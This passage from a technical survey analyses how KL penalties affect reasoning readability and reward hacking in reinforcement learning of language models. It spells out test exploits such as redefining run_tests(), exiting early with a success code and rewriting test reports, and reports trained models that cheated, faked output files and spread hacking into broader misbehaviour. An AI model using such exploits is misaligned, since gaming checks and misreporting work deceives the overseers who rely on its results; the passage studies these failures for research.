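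Mixing languages may help some models reason. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied models that reason in Chinese and English, and identified training on rule-based rewards as the stage that leads to mixing. When they forced a model to stay in one language, its accuracy on 500 maths problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. They also trained a small classifier to predict when switching languages would help, and using it to guide the model's choices raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

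Forcing a finished model to stop mixing languages probably reduces its accuracy more than training it to use one language from the start. In DeepSeek's smaller experiment, training for one language from the start made little difference to maths performance. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also cites work in which responses without mixing were more accurate on logic problems. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that mixing improves reasoning.

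If mixing languages does help, a KL penalty can't prevent it from becoming more common. Suppose the reference model mixes languages in 5% of its responses, and those responses are three times as likely to be correct as the others. They then make up about 14% of its correct responses. At the optimum under a very small penalty, the trained model also mixes languages in about 14% of its responses. The penalty preserves the traits of the reference model's correct responses, which may differ from those of its responses overall.

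The language-consistency reward has the opposite weakness. It works well on the one quality it measures, but a response can be entirely in English and still make no sense. Adding more rewards doesn't necessarily protect the qualities that none of them measure. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), models trained with additional rewards alongside the one for correct answers still lost some linguistic diversity in their reasoning.

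### Evidence of illegible reasoning

Some models' reasoning has become much stranger than a mixture of two languages. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage that the evaluation organisation METR found while testing OpenAI's GPT-5, with lines such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Passages like this show that the problem can occur in a leading model, but they don't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented it.

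The evidence on open models is weaker than it first appeared. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) used GPT-4o to grade the reasoning of R1 and other models, and found that R1's was often illegible. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the R1 test with the same questions and grading code but a different hosting company.

| R1's responses to 100 science questions | Original host | New host |
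|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

The most likely explanation is a faulty installation at the first host. On questions where the original reasoning had been highly illegible, the first host's answers were wrong 78% of the time and the second host's 48%. Jose replied that the new results were convincing and that the paper had not supported some of its claims with good evidence. Another post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also describes how illegible reasoning was difficult to reproduce with open models, and problems with using a model judge to detect it. R1's supposed gibberish is therefore poor evidence about the effects of its training, though R1-Zero's mixing of languages is well documented.

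Sullivan and Koller tested more directly whether training on rule-based rewards makes reasoning harder to follow. They took three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained each on school-level maths problems in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating written solutions. To measure readability, they gave three other small models part of each trained model's reasoning, without the question, and had them predict the answer it was leading to. The reasoning counted as more readable the more often these models predicted the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

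Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning wrote reasoning that was harder to follow than those trained by imitation, even when their accuracy was similar. In one example, a model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. The Qwen model showed almost no difference. Before training, its first answer was correct on 41% of the problems, but it often went on to invent and answer further questions. Much of what it had to learn was to stop after the first answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts mainly when a model has to discover new behaviour.

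Three small models are weak evidence for that conclusion, and a model trained to imitate written solutions naturally learns to write readably. The experiment compares two training methods and doesn't isolate the effect of a KL penalty. Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement learning runs were also bad at following each other's reasoning, which is the experiment's most suggestive result about the penalty. We would expect this if the reward doesn't constrain the wording and each run drifts in its own direction. A penalty for moving away from a shared reference model would make the runs' wording more similar.

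They also prove that limiting language drift limits the reward a model can reach, and infer that monitoring can't improve without hurting performance on the hardest tasks. This result depends heavily on their definition of drift, and would otherwise be a serious objection to any penalty that protects readability. They measure drift as the forward KL divergence from human language to the policy, over both the reasoning and the answer. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time, and a policy writes exactly as they do except that it makes the mistake less often. Every response is still one that a person might have written, but the policy's drift is 0.14 nats if it errs 1% of the time and 1.06 nats if it errs once in a million tries, and it grows without limit as the errors disappear.

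In the reverse direction, which the KL penalty uses, a policy that never makes the mistake is only 0.11 nats from human language. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a successful model must either reason in unusual ways or attach correct answers to incorrect reasoning. But unusual reasoning can be clear, as a new mathematical proof often is. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

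### Mixing in pretraining text

An older way to protect unmeasured abilities is to keep training on ordinary text. OpenAI did this in 2022 for InstructGPT, a model that learned to follow instructions through RLHF. According to Lambert, the purpose was to repair falling scores on public language benchmarks. The objective became

E[r] − β · KL(π‖ref) + γ · E[log π(x)]

where x is a passage from the original pretraining data and γ sets the strength of the new term. If the policy becomes worse at predicting such passages, their log-probability falls and so does the objective.

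Maximising the average log-probability of text from a fixed source is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from that source. The pretraining term therefore penalises the policy for losing the ability to write kinds of text found in that source, which the reverse KL penalty hardly does. The pretraining term also covers subjects that never come up in the training prompts.

The pretraining mix, however, is an imprecise way to keep reasoning readable. A model can distinguish a web page from a maths prompt, so it could keep predicting web pages well while solving maths problems in an obscure shorthand. The KL penalty at least applies to the reasoning itself.

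### Where the penalty is too narrow or too broad

Developers usually compute the KL penalty only on responses to the training prompts. If those prompts are all maths problems, the penalty restrains changes in how the policy answers maths problems. It doesn't measure changes in how the policy writes letters or translates text, although the policy uses the same weights for those tasks.

On the training prompts themselves, the penalty covers more than it needs to. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, splits the divergence into three parts:

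- the change in how often the policy is correct
- the change in the proportions among its correct responses
- the change in the proportions among its wrong responses

Only the part of the KL penalty that applies to correct responses helps keep good answers readable. The part that applies to the pass rate resists the improvement training is meant to produce, and the part that applies to wrong responses preserves the reference model's mistakes.

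How much the penalty resists improvement depends on the direction of the divergence. In the earlier example of a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand tries, the optimal policy under the reverse divergence almost never fails at β = 0.05. Under the forward divergence, whose gradient k3 matches on average when used in the loss, the optimal policy fails 5% of the time. Reducing β to 0.001 cuts that to 0.1%, but it also makes the pull towards readable answers fifty times weaker, because β multiplies all three parts.

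The paper's alternative, CoKL, penalises only changes among correct responses. Before training, the reference model answers a separate set of prompts, which can come from outside the training task, and the software keeps the correct answers. During training, the software compares these with the policy's correct answers to the same prompts. For any value of β, the optimal policy under this penalty is always correct and gives correct responses in the same proportions as the reference model. A developer can therefore use a strong penalty to protect the style of correct answers without lowering the best achievable pass rate.

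CoKL works only on prompts where the reference model can already produce a correct answer, and it discards the rest. On the hardest problems, where Sullivan and Koller expect language to drift most, the reference model produces no correct answer to imitate.

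## How a weak penalty treats an exploit under graded and pass-or-fail rewards

Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, a model solves a coding problem honestly in 20% of its attempts and uses an exploit in 0.1% of them. The closed-form optimum shows what a KL penalty of a given strength does to that exploit. Dividing the exploit's probability by that of an honest success cancels the constant Z:

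π\*(exploit) / π\*(honest) = ( ref(exploit) / ref(honest) ) · exp( score difference / β )

The odds of an exploit relative to an honest success are therefore their odds under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the score difference and β. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same ratio to explain why reinforcement learning makes responses less varied. The percentages below come from applying the ratio to invented cases, not from training runs.

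### When the exploit scores higher

A reward model gives graded scores and may overrate the exploit. For example, it might score a failure 0, an honest success 1 and the exploit 1.5.

| β | Odds of exploit to honest success | Failures | Honest successes | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.005 | 79.9% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.008 | 59.3% | 40.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 91.9% | 5.6% |
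| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.01% | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| 0.05 | 110 | Almost 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

As β shrinks, the rate of honest success rises to about 92% and then falls below 1%, while the average score keeps increasing. A single overrated response is enough to produce the same kind of rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

The exploit becomes more likely than honest success once β drops below the score difference divided by log(ref(honest)/ref(exploit)), which is 0.5/log 200 = 0.094 here. Even if the exploit were a thousand times rarer, the threshold would fall only to 0.041.

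A forward KL penalty, which is effectively what k3 in the loss gives, offers even less protection. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under a forward penalty, all other responses together get at most β/Δ of the probability, where Δ is the top response's lead in score. At β = 0.1, the exploit therefore gets at least 80%, however rare it was. At the exact optimum, it gets 91%, compared with 43% under the usual reverse KL penalty.

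### When both responses pass

A test suite that accepts the exploit gives it the same score as an honest solution. The score difference is zero, so the exponential factor is 1 and the odds of an exploit relative to an honest solution stay at 0.005 for every β above zero. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy passes almost every time, with 99.5% honest successes and 0.5% exploits. Both have become five times as common because failures have almost disappeared.

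A β of 0.05 gives the overrated exploit 99% of the probability under a graded reward but leaves it at 0.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. This difference is the best theoretical argument for a weak penalty on rule-based rewards.

### Hard prompts

The argument depends on the reference model succeeding honestly more often than it uses the exploit. On a harder problem, it might succeed honestly in only 0.001% of attempts and still use the exploit in 0.1%. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of the exploit. A pass-or-fail reward preserves these odds too, so about 99% of passing responses are exploits at every β.

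What β does change is how often the policy passes. Write p for the reference model's pass rate, counting honest successes and exploits together. The optimum multiplies the weight of every passing response by exp(1/β) and leaves the failures' total weight at 1 − p, so

pass rate = p · exp(1/β) / ( 1 − p + p · exp(1/β) )

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same formula. On the hard prompt, p is 0.00101. At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is 22,026, so passing responses have a total weight of 22.2 and failures have 1.0, which gives a pass rate of 96%.

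| β | Ordinary prompt: pass rate | Ordinary prompt: exploits | Hard prompt: pass rate | Hard prompt: exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 97.4% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.5% | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| 0.05 | Almost 100% | 0.5% | Almost 100% | 99.0% |

The exploit columns give the share of all responses that use the exploit. A developer watching the training reward would see responses to the hard prompt go from almost never passing to almost always passing, which looks like success.

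A firmer penalty does restrain the exploit here. At β = 0.2, the policy still fails the hard prompt 87% of the time, while it passes the ordinary one 97% of the time. But the penalty restrains every rare way of passing, so it would have held back the 0.1% just as much if they had been genuine solutions.

Measuring the KL divergence doesn't separate the two cases either. Because this optimum changes only the pass rate, the exact formula for the divergence in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on training with unreliable checkers, reduces to its pass-rate term. If μ is the new pass rate, the divergence equals

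μ · log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) · log( (1 − μ)/(1 − p) )

As β approaches zero, this optimum's divergence rises toward a maximum of log(1/p), which is 1.6 nats on the ordinary prompt and 6.9 on the hard one. A KL target of 10 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful text, would therefore allow the exploit to take over completely.

Because the same β leads to such different pass rates, Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate and working out β from it. A 90% target requires β = 0.45 if the reference model passes half the time, 0.23 if it passes a tenth of the time, and 0.11 on the hard prompt. This makes β easier to interpret, but if β were set this way for each prompt under an exploitable rule, the penalty would be weakest on the prompts where a pass is most likely to be an exploit.

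### Repeated updates in GRPO

GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further on hard prompts. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses an idealised version that solves its penalised objective exactly in each round and then recomputes the advantages from the new policy. All passing responses share one advantage, so each round preserves the reference odds of exploit to honest success. The odds of passing follow the recursion

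odds of passing after this round = odds of passing under the reference · exp( 1/(β·s) )

where s is the standard deviation of the reward under the previous round's policy. (A small constant keeps s from reaching zero.) For a pass-or-fail reward, s is never much above 0.5, and it is smallest when the policy nearly always fails or nearly always passes.

On the hard prompt, s starts at 0.032, so β = 0.1 has the same effect as β = 0.003 with an undivided reward. Even β = 1 lets the pass rate reach almost 100% after one ideal round, though it holds the rate at 0.3% when the reward is undivided. Mroueh proves that wherever the recursion settles, the pass rate is higher than the reference model's. The proof covers anything the checker accepts, so it also shows that GRPO amplifies exploits.

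Actual training is less extreme because GRPO estimates s from a small group of samples. On such a prompt, most groups of 16 contain no pass, so the reward gives no signal. When a group contains exactly one pass, that response gets an advantage of √15, or 3.9, whereas the exact formula gives 31. The analysis also leaves out clipping and assumes that the policy can take any form.

Mroueh tested the theory by training a model with half a billion parameters on school maths problems at β = 0.1. Average success on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success barely improved on questions the model had never solved before training, as the recursion predicts for p = 0. For questions with a reasonable starting pass rate, the optimal success rate at this β is close to 100%, so a real training run can stop far short of the optimum.

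### Do exploits become more common on harder tasks?

The hard-prompt example keeps the exploit rate at 0.1% and lowers only the honest success rate. If models also attempt exploits more often on hard tasks, exploits become even more likely relative to honest successes.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting exploits in three puzzle games, such as a hidden file containing the solution. They made the games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most of the five models and three games, the exploit rate rose with every step. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tasks that chain several steps, with exploits rare in chains of one or two steps and rising sharply at five. Both papers tested finished models, so their results are evidence about the odds of an exploit at the start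 of training, not about how training changes those odds.

*Kevin* (2025) describes this problem in training models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the existing implementation it was supposed to replace. The paper's explanation is that the model couldn't write correct kernels, so the exploits were probably the only responses that earned any reward, and GRPO's division reinforced them disproportionately.

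The team switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters. The odds formula also supports this choice, because raising honest success on the hard prompt from 0.001% to 1% before training would cut the exploit's share of passing responses from 99% to 9%. The stronger model still found exploits, so the team had to add stricter checks.

### Training with no penalty

At β = 0, where every policy that always passes is equally good, the result depends on the training algorithm. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, study a simple table model in which each possible response has its own adjustable score. They show that for two passing answers, one GRPO update changes the log of their odds by an average of

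η · A · K · ( π(first) − π(second) )

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of a passing response and K is the number of samples per prompt. The commoner answer therefore gains on the rarer one, and gains faster as the gap widens. Eventually the rarer one stops turning up in the samples. In groups of 16, the hard prompt's exploit appears about once in 63 groups and its honest solution once in 6,250.

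Removing the penalty can entrench an exploit where honest work is rare, though it can suppress one where honest work is common. Let w be a response's weight before all the weights are rescaled to add up to one, starting at its reference probability. With exact gradient updates in the table model, the difference between the 1/w values of any two passing answers stays constant. On the hard prompt this difference is 100,000 − 1,000 = 99,000, so the honest solution's weight can grow by only 1%, while the exploit's can grow without limit. By the time the policy passes 99% of the time, more than 99.99% of its passes are exploits. On the ordinary prompt, the exploit's share of the passes drops from 0.5% to less than 0.03%.

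Chance in sampling also affects which answer the model settles on. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that a tabular model trained with GRPO, a small enough learning rate and no KL penalty ends up giving a single answer with probability 1. When Lochab and colleagues started all the correct answers at equal probability, the model settled on an arbitrary one.

Ordinary gradient updates cause the bias towards common answers. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse the natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. With exact gradients, its reward term raises the score of every passing answer by the same amount, so their odds relative to one another stay the same.

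A tiny penalty doesn't guarantee the ideal odds either. Dymetman optimised the penalised objective exactly for a toy model that writes three-token sequences, nine of which pass. At β = 0.1, the model put 97% of its probability on one of the nine. The toy model was too simple to represent the ideal policy, but a fuller version that could represent it also collapsed when β was small. Starting from the solution for a moderate β made the collapse much milder. A developer who wants the ideal odds may therefore do better by lowering β gradually than by starting near zero.

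Several methods counter this collapse by making the probabilities of passing answers more equal. Lochab and colleagues penalise an uneven spread of probability among these answers, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of rare ones, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its probability. All of these rely on the checker's verdict. If they made the exploit and the honest solution equally likely, they would raise the honest solution from 1% of passes to half on the hard prompt, provided training ever sampled it, but they would also raise the exploit from 0.5% to half on the ordinary prompt.

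### Habits that spread between prompts

The calculations so far treat each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts honestly 95% of the time and almost never solves the other, harder half. If it can't tell the two kinds apart and tries the exploit equally often on both, each extra percentage point of exploiting raises the pass rate by 0.05 points on the ordinary prompts and by almost a full point on the hard ones. The large gain on the hard prompts therefore pushes the policy towards exploiting on the ordinary ones too.

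*Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), shows an exploit spreading in roughly this way. They fine-tuned models on another model's answers to number puzzles. That model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and exploits made up 1.2% of the examples. After GRPO, one 7-billion-parameter model exploited the tests in 96% of its responses and solved fewer puzzles honestly. Exploits would have remained a small minority if GRPO had preserved their original odds.

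The behavior also carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Before this training, 3% of the model's solutions that passed the visible tests were exploits, and afterwards 38% were. On harder problems from the site LeetCode, the share was 14%, so difficulty alone doesn't determine how often a trained model cheats.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares training on deliberately exploitable tasks with ordinary training on code. On problems whose tests conflict with the instructions, one model exploited the tests 52% of the time after training on the exploitable tasks and 0.5% of the time after ordinary training. For a second model, the rates were 13% and 6.4%. Exploits evidently spread much less when training seldom rewards them.

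### When a rule gives graded scores

The odds between the exploit and the honest solution stay fixed only if both get the same score, and many rule-based rewards don't ensure that. Developers often add points for format or brevity, or give partial credit for each test passed. If an honest program passes nine of ten tests and earns 0.9, while an exploit passes all ten and earns 1, the gap of 0.1 multiplies the exploit's odds by 7 at β = 0.05 and by 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a gap of only 0.01 also multiplies them by 22,000. On the ordinary prompt, that would bring the odds back to 110 to 1 in the exploit's favour. Training may stop long before this optimum, but smaller scoring differences can matter as β approaches zero.

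Checkers also create gaps by rejecting correct work. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used two language models to recheck maths responses that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong, and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of the checker's errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation. At the start of one training run, the checker found no correct response for half the prompts, but the language models found none for only 35%. On the other 15% of prompts, the policy had solved the problem but earned nothing, so an exploit that passed the checker would have been the only response rewarded.

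A developer can also reward exploits less than correct honest solutions. Khalifa and colleagues gave detected exploits a score of 1 − c, with c set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. At the closed-form optimum, this multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(−c/β), so a weaker KL penalty makes the deduction more effective. With c = 0.25 and β = 0.05, the odds on the hard prompt fall from 100 to 0.67. In the experiment, all three deductions kept exploits below 20%, larger ones worked better, and honest performance continued to improve. The method requires a program that can recognise the exploit, which was easy here because every exploit involved editing a file that the model was not supposed to change.

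## How often rule-based rewards are exploited, and whether a KL penalty prevents it

The closed-form examples used invented exploit rates. Liu and colleagues argued for β = 0 because a rule stays as accurate on unfamiliar responses as on familiar ones, but this does not show how accurate the rule is on either. Researchers who checked real training tasks have found many errors, which fall into four groups.

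| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The check passes wrong work | A response replaces the function that runs the tests with one that does nothing |
| The check rejects correct work | The answer key has "x > 3", and the model writes the same set as an interval, (3, ∞) |
| The model can find the answer | A readable file contains the secret key that the model has to work out |
| The reward covers only part of the task | A medical answer earns full marks for the right letter, with no reasoning |

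*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) introduced the coding environment in which a model can replace the test function. The environment tests each program by calling a function named run_tests(). If a response defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one, so an empty function lets any program pass and earn the same reward as a correct solution.

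### Weak tests and leaked answers in TMax

Ivison and colleagues audited the 14,601 terminal tasks they had generated for TMax. A model judge, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, gave each task one label and then tried to repair the tasks with the three most common problems.

| Judge's label | Tasks | Share | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too weak | 11,160 | 76.4% | 10,990 |
| Answer leaked | 1,592 | 10.9% | 1,018 |
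| Instructions contradict the tests | 441 | 3.0% | 432 |
| Other problems | 283 | 1.9% | 0 |
| No problem found | 1,125 | 7.7% | – |

A task got the first label if a model could pass its tests without fully completing it. The 76.4% is therefore the share of tasks with a loophole, and doesn't measure how often the policy used one. The labels are also the judgement of a single model, GPT 5.6 Sol. It wrote the repairs too, and the repaired tasks were not labelled again. It may be too quick to call a test weak, or it may have missed faults in the 1,125 tasks it approved.

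The training results are better evidence that the labels mean something.

| Training data for the 9-billion-parameter model | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| Tasks before repair | 59.8% | 27.3% |
| Tasks after repair | 65.6% | 29.6% |

The repairs raised the score on Terminal-Bench Lite by 5.8 points, about twice the standard error of that gain. The gain of 2.3 points on the harder benchmark is within the noise. Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped by making the model less likely to rely on shortcuts. But the repairs also removed contradictions between instructions and tests, and the team dropped 1,036 tasks, so closing loopholes may not explain the whole gain. Training on the unrepaired tasks produced nearly two thirds of the total improvement on Terminal-Bench Lite, so weak tests evidently didn't stop the model from learning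 real skills.

The team also lightly checked the trained model's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found two clear hacks. In one, the model had to recover a cipher's key by attacking the cipher, but it imported the key from the cipher's code instead. It called this cheating in its reasoning and submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results table by hand. Both attempts scored 0, so they didn't inflate the benchmark result. They show that a model trained with β = 0 sometimes cheats, but without a matching run at a higher β, they don't show that the missing KL penalty was the cause.

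### Correct answers marked wrong

The previous section's figure, that 38.5% of a maths checker's rejections were mistaken, has stronger support than the TMax labels. Xu and colleagues based it on 226,000 rejected responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out any response without a properly marked final answer. They counted a rejection as mistaken only if two language models agreed that the response was correct. They reviewed 200 of these cases by hand and found one error.

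The figure is a share of rejections, so it would be smaller as a share of all responses. During training on 5,000 difficult questions, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of responses on average. By the end of training, the model had given at least one correct response that received no reward on roughly half of the questions.

These errors mainly slow learning, because GRPO gets no signal from a prompt if the checker rejects every response. To address this, Xu and colleagues introduced TinyV, a small language model that rechecks answers the rule has rejected. TinyV raised pass rates by up to 10% on a benchmark they designed around hard-to-check answers, and training converged faster.

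Adding TinyV makes the reward partly learned. TinyV can only turn rejections into passes, so any mistakes it adds are false passes. A policy could learn to write wrong answers that TinyV accepts, so the original argument for a KL penalty applies again.

### Random errors and consistent errors

A checker can make many mistakes without giving the policy anything to exploit. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using deliberately damaged checkers. One reversed its verdict at random 10% of the time. Another checked only whether the response was in the right format. Hou then graded the trained models on new questions with the undamaged checker.

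| Reward in training | Accuracy (two seeds where given) |
|---|---|
| No training | 18.3% |
| Correct checker | 44.4% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 42.1%, 45.9% |
| Format only | 26.0%, 22.5% |

Random reversals barely reduced the gain, while the format check eliminated most of it. The model trained on format put 97% of its responses in the right format, so it had nearly maximised its reward.

To see why random errors matter so little, let ε be the chance of a reversal, and let c be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

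(1 − 2ε) · c + ε

If the checker makes random errors at a rate of ε = 0.1, a correct response receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one receives 0.1, whatever the mistake. An exploit, by contrast, passes every time, so the policy can learn to repeat it.

Hou argues that GRPO's normalisation and the Adam optimiser together cancel the factor of 1 − 2ε. Normalisation alone doesn't cancel it. If half the responses are correct and 10% of verdicts are reversed, a correct response gets an advantage of +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, an average of 0.8. Adam can compensate because it rescales updates by their recent size. The remaining noise does some harm at higher error rates. With 30% of verdicts reversed, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain on separate validation questions.

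The asymmetry in Hou's title is between training and picking the best of several finished answers. With a perfect checker, choosing from 32 answers gave 77.2% accuracy, but reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts cut this to 53.1%, because a single false pass can determine which answer is chosen. Hou's experiment reverses passes and rejections at the same rate, so it doesn't show which kind of error is more harmful. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that false rejections mostly waste good responses. Consistent false passes are more dangerous because they reward the wrong behaviour.

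### Rewards that miss part of the task

A rule-based check can measure everything it covers correctly and still omit something important. Earlier work on medical multiple-choice questions found two such problems. Some responses contained no reasoning, and the tags meant for it held only a sentence naming the treatment. In others, the reasoning appeared outside the tags.

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, added a penalty for each:

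R = w₁ · correctness − w₂ · early answer − w₃ · misplaced text

The developer chooses the positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. The early-answer penalty uses a small language model to compare the reasoning with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and subtracts points if the similarity is above a threshold. The last term deducts a fixed amount if there are too many words before the reasoning tags.

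Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning, less hacking and good accuracy. But their penalties cover only the two habits people had already noticed, so a response that filled the reasoning tags with irrelevant medical text could avoid both. Their training loss has no KL term, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a KL penalty would have preserved the reasoning.

A policy can also exploit a reward whose parts are badly weighted. Wong and colleagues trained a model to write short biographies, using a reward that combined the number of facts, the share that were true and the quality of the writing, scored partly by model judges. With equal weights, the share of true facts rose from 23% to 49%. When they doubled the weight on the number of facts, the model filled its biographies with invented dates and places, and the share fell to 11%. This happened with a KL penalty of β =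 0.001.

### Which models find an exploit

Models don't always learn to exploit a loophole in their tests. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on their number puzzles, where a model could rewrite the test file. Two learned to exploit the task, and the other six got better at the puzzles. One of the two, a model with 3 billion parameters, exploited the task in about 60% of its responses by changing the target number to one it could reach, rather than by rewriting the test file.

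The models that became much worse after fine-tuning had been fine-tuned on examples that included cheating. Khalifa and colleagues had kept only the teacher's answers that passed the tests, a common way to clean such data, but this didn't remove the exploits because they pass the tests by definition. In another experiment, they used 2,000 examples each time and varied the share of exploits. Models fine-tuned on 5% exploits generally started cheating later in reinforcement learning than those fine-tuned on 10% or 20%. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all, even after fine-tuning on the original examples.

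Trained agents can cheat often when a shortcut is easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as near-copies of the test data among the training data. Model judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. The rate was 72.5% for the near-copies and 82.5% when the same entities appeared in both the training and test data, but 16.3% on a task with no real pattern to learn. Because these tasks were designed to elicit cheating, the rates don't estimate how often agents cheat on ordinary training tasks.

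### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned exploits in its own coding environments also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding. Scores for misbehaviour did not rise when training penalised the exploits. If the finding holds generally, rewarding false passes in coding tasks can lead to misbehaviour outside coding as well as bad programs.

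Attempts to reproduce the spread from reward hacking to broader misbehaviour have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that hacking was easy to produce in open models but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model failed 65% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of cases on three other tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on exploitable tasks and found no such spread.

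### Varying β on exploitable tests

Golechha and colleagues also came closest to testing the KL penalty directly. They trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming contest problems, and left three loopholes in the tests. A program could exit early with the code for success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or change the test report to show failures as passes. The prompt described these exploits and told the model not to use them. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for using the right format.

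They trained each model with β set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and also tried 0.1 on the 32-billion-parameter model. All four models learned to hack under most of these settings. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack faster when β was lower.

| Experiment | Models | β | Hacking | Honest performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues, March 2026 | Four, with 7 to 120 billion parameters | 0, 0.005, 0.02; also 0.1 for one model | All learned to hack at most settings | Not compared |
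| Golechha, Black and Bloom, June 2026 | Two, with 32 billion parameters each | 0 and 0.02 | Learned with and without the penalty | Not compared |
| Wong and colleagues, November 2026 | One, with 4 billion parameters | 0.001 | Learned without a description of the exploit | Measured only at this β |

The closed-form optimum predicts this. At β = 0.02, a reward of 1 for passing multiplies the odds of a passing response by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. An exploit that the reference model uses once in a billion tries would still account for most responses if honest success were even rarer. In the previous section, the exploit dominated the responses to the hard prompt even at β = 0.1. A penalty this small can delay the exploit, but the theory gives little reason to think it will prevent it.

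A much larger β might prevent hacking, but none of these experiments tried one. It would probably also slow honest learning. The experiments provide little evidence about that effect, because Golechha and colleagues chose problems so hard that the models they trained solved fewer than 2% of them. A useful experiment would use problems that the model can learn to solve, with loopholes in the tests, and would report both hacking and honest success at several values of β.

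It would also need many runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained two models in 325 runs on LeetCode problems with exploitable tests and recorded when hacking first reached half of all responses. The timing varied so much between runs with identical settings that the median of five runs differed from the median of five others by 24% on average. The March sweep appears to have used one run per setting, so small differences in when hacking began may be due to chance.

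Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt, the order of the problems and the size of the model, but not β. More responses per prompt made hacking start sooner. A model that hacked more often before training didn't always reach the halfway point earlier. A developer who changes β and the learning rate together therefore can't tell which change delayed an exploit.

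Training without a KL penalty doesn't always lead to hacking either, because it can't reinforce an exploit that never appears in the samples. In another experiment, Golechha and colleagues taught the models about the exploits through invented articles and did not mention the exploits in the prompts. With β = 0, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

### Exploits that the reasoning leaves out

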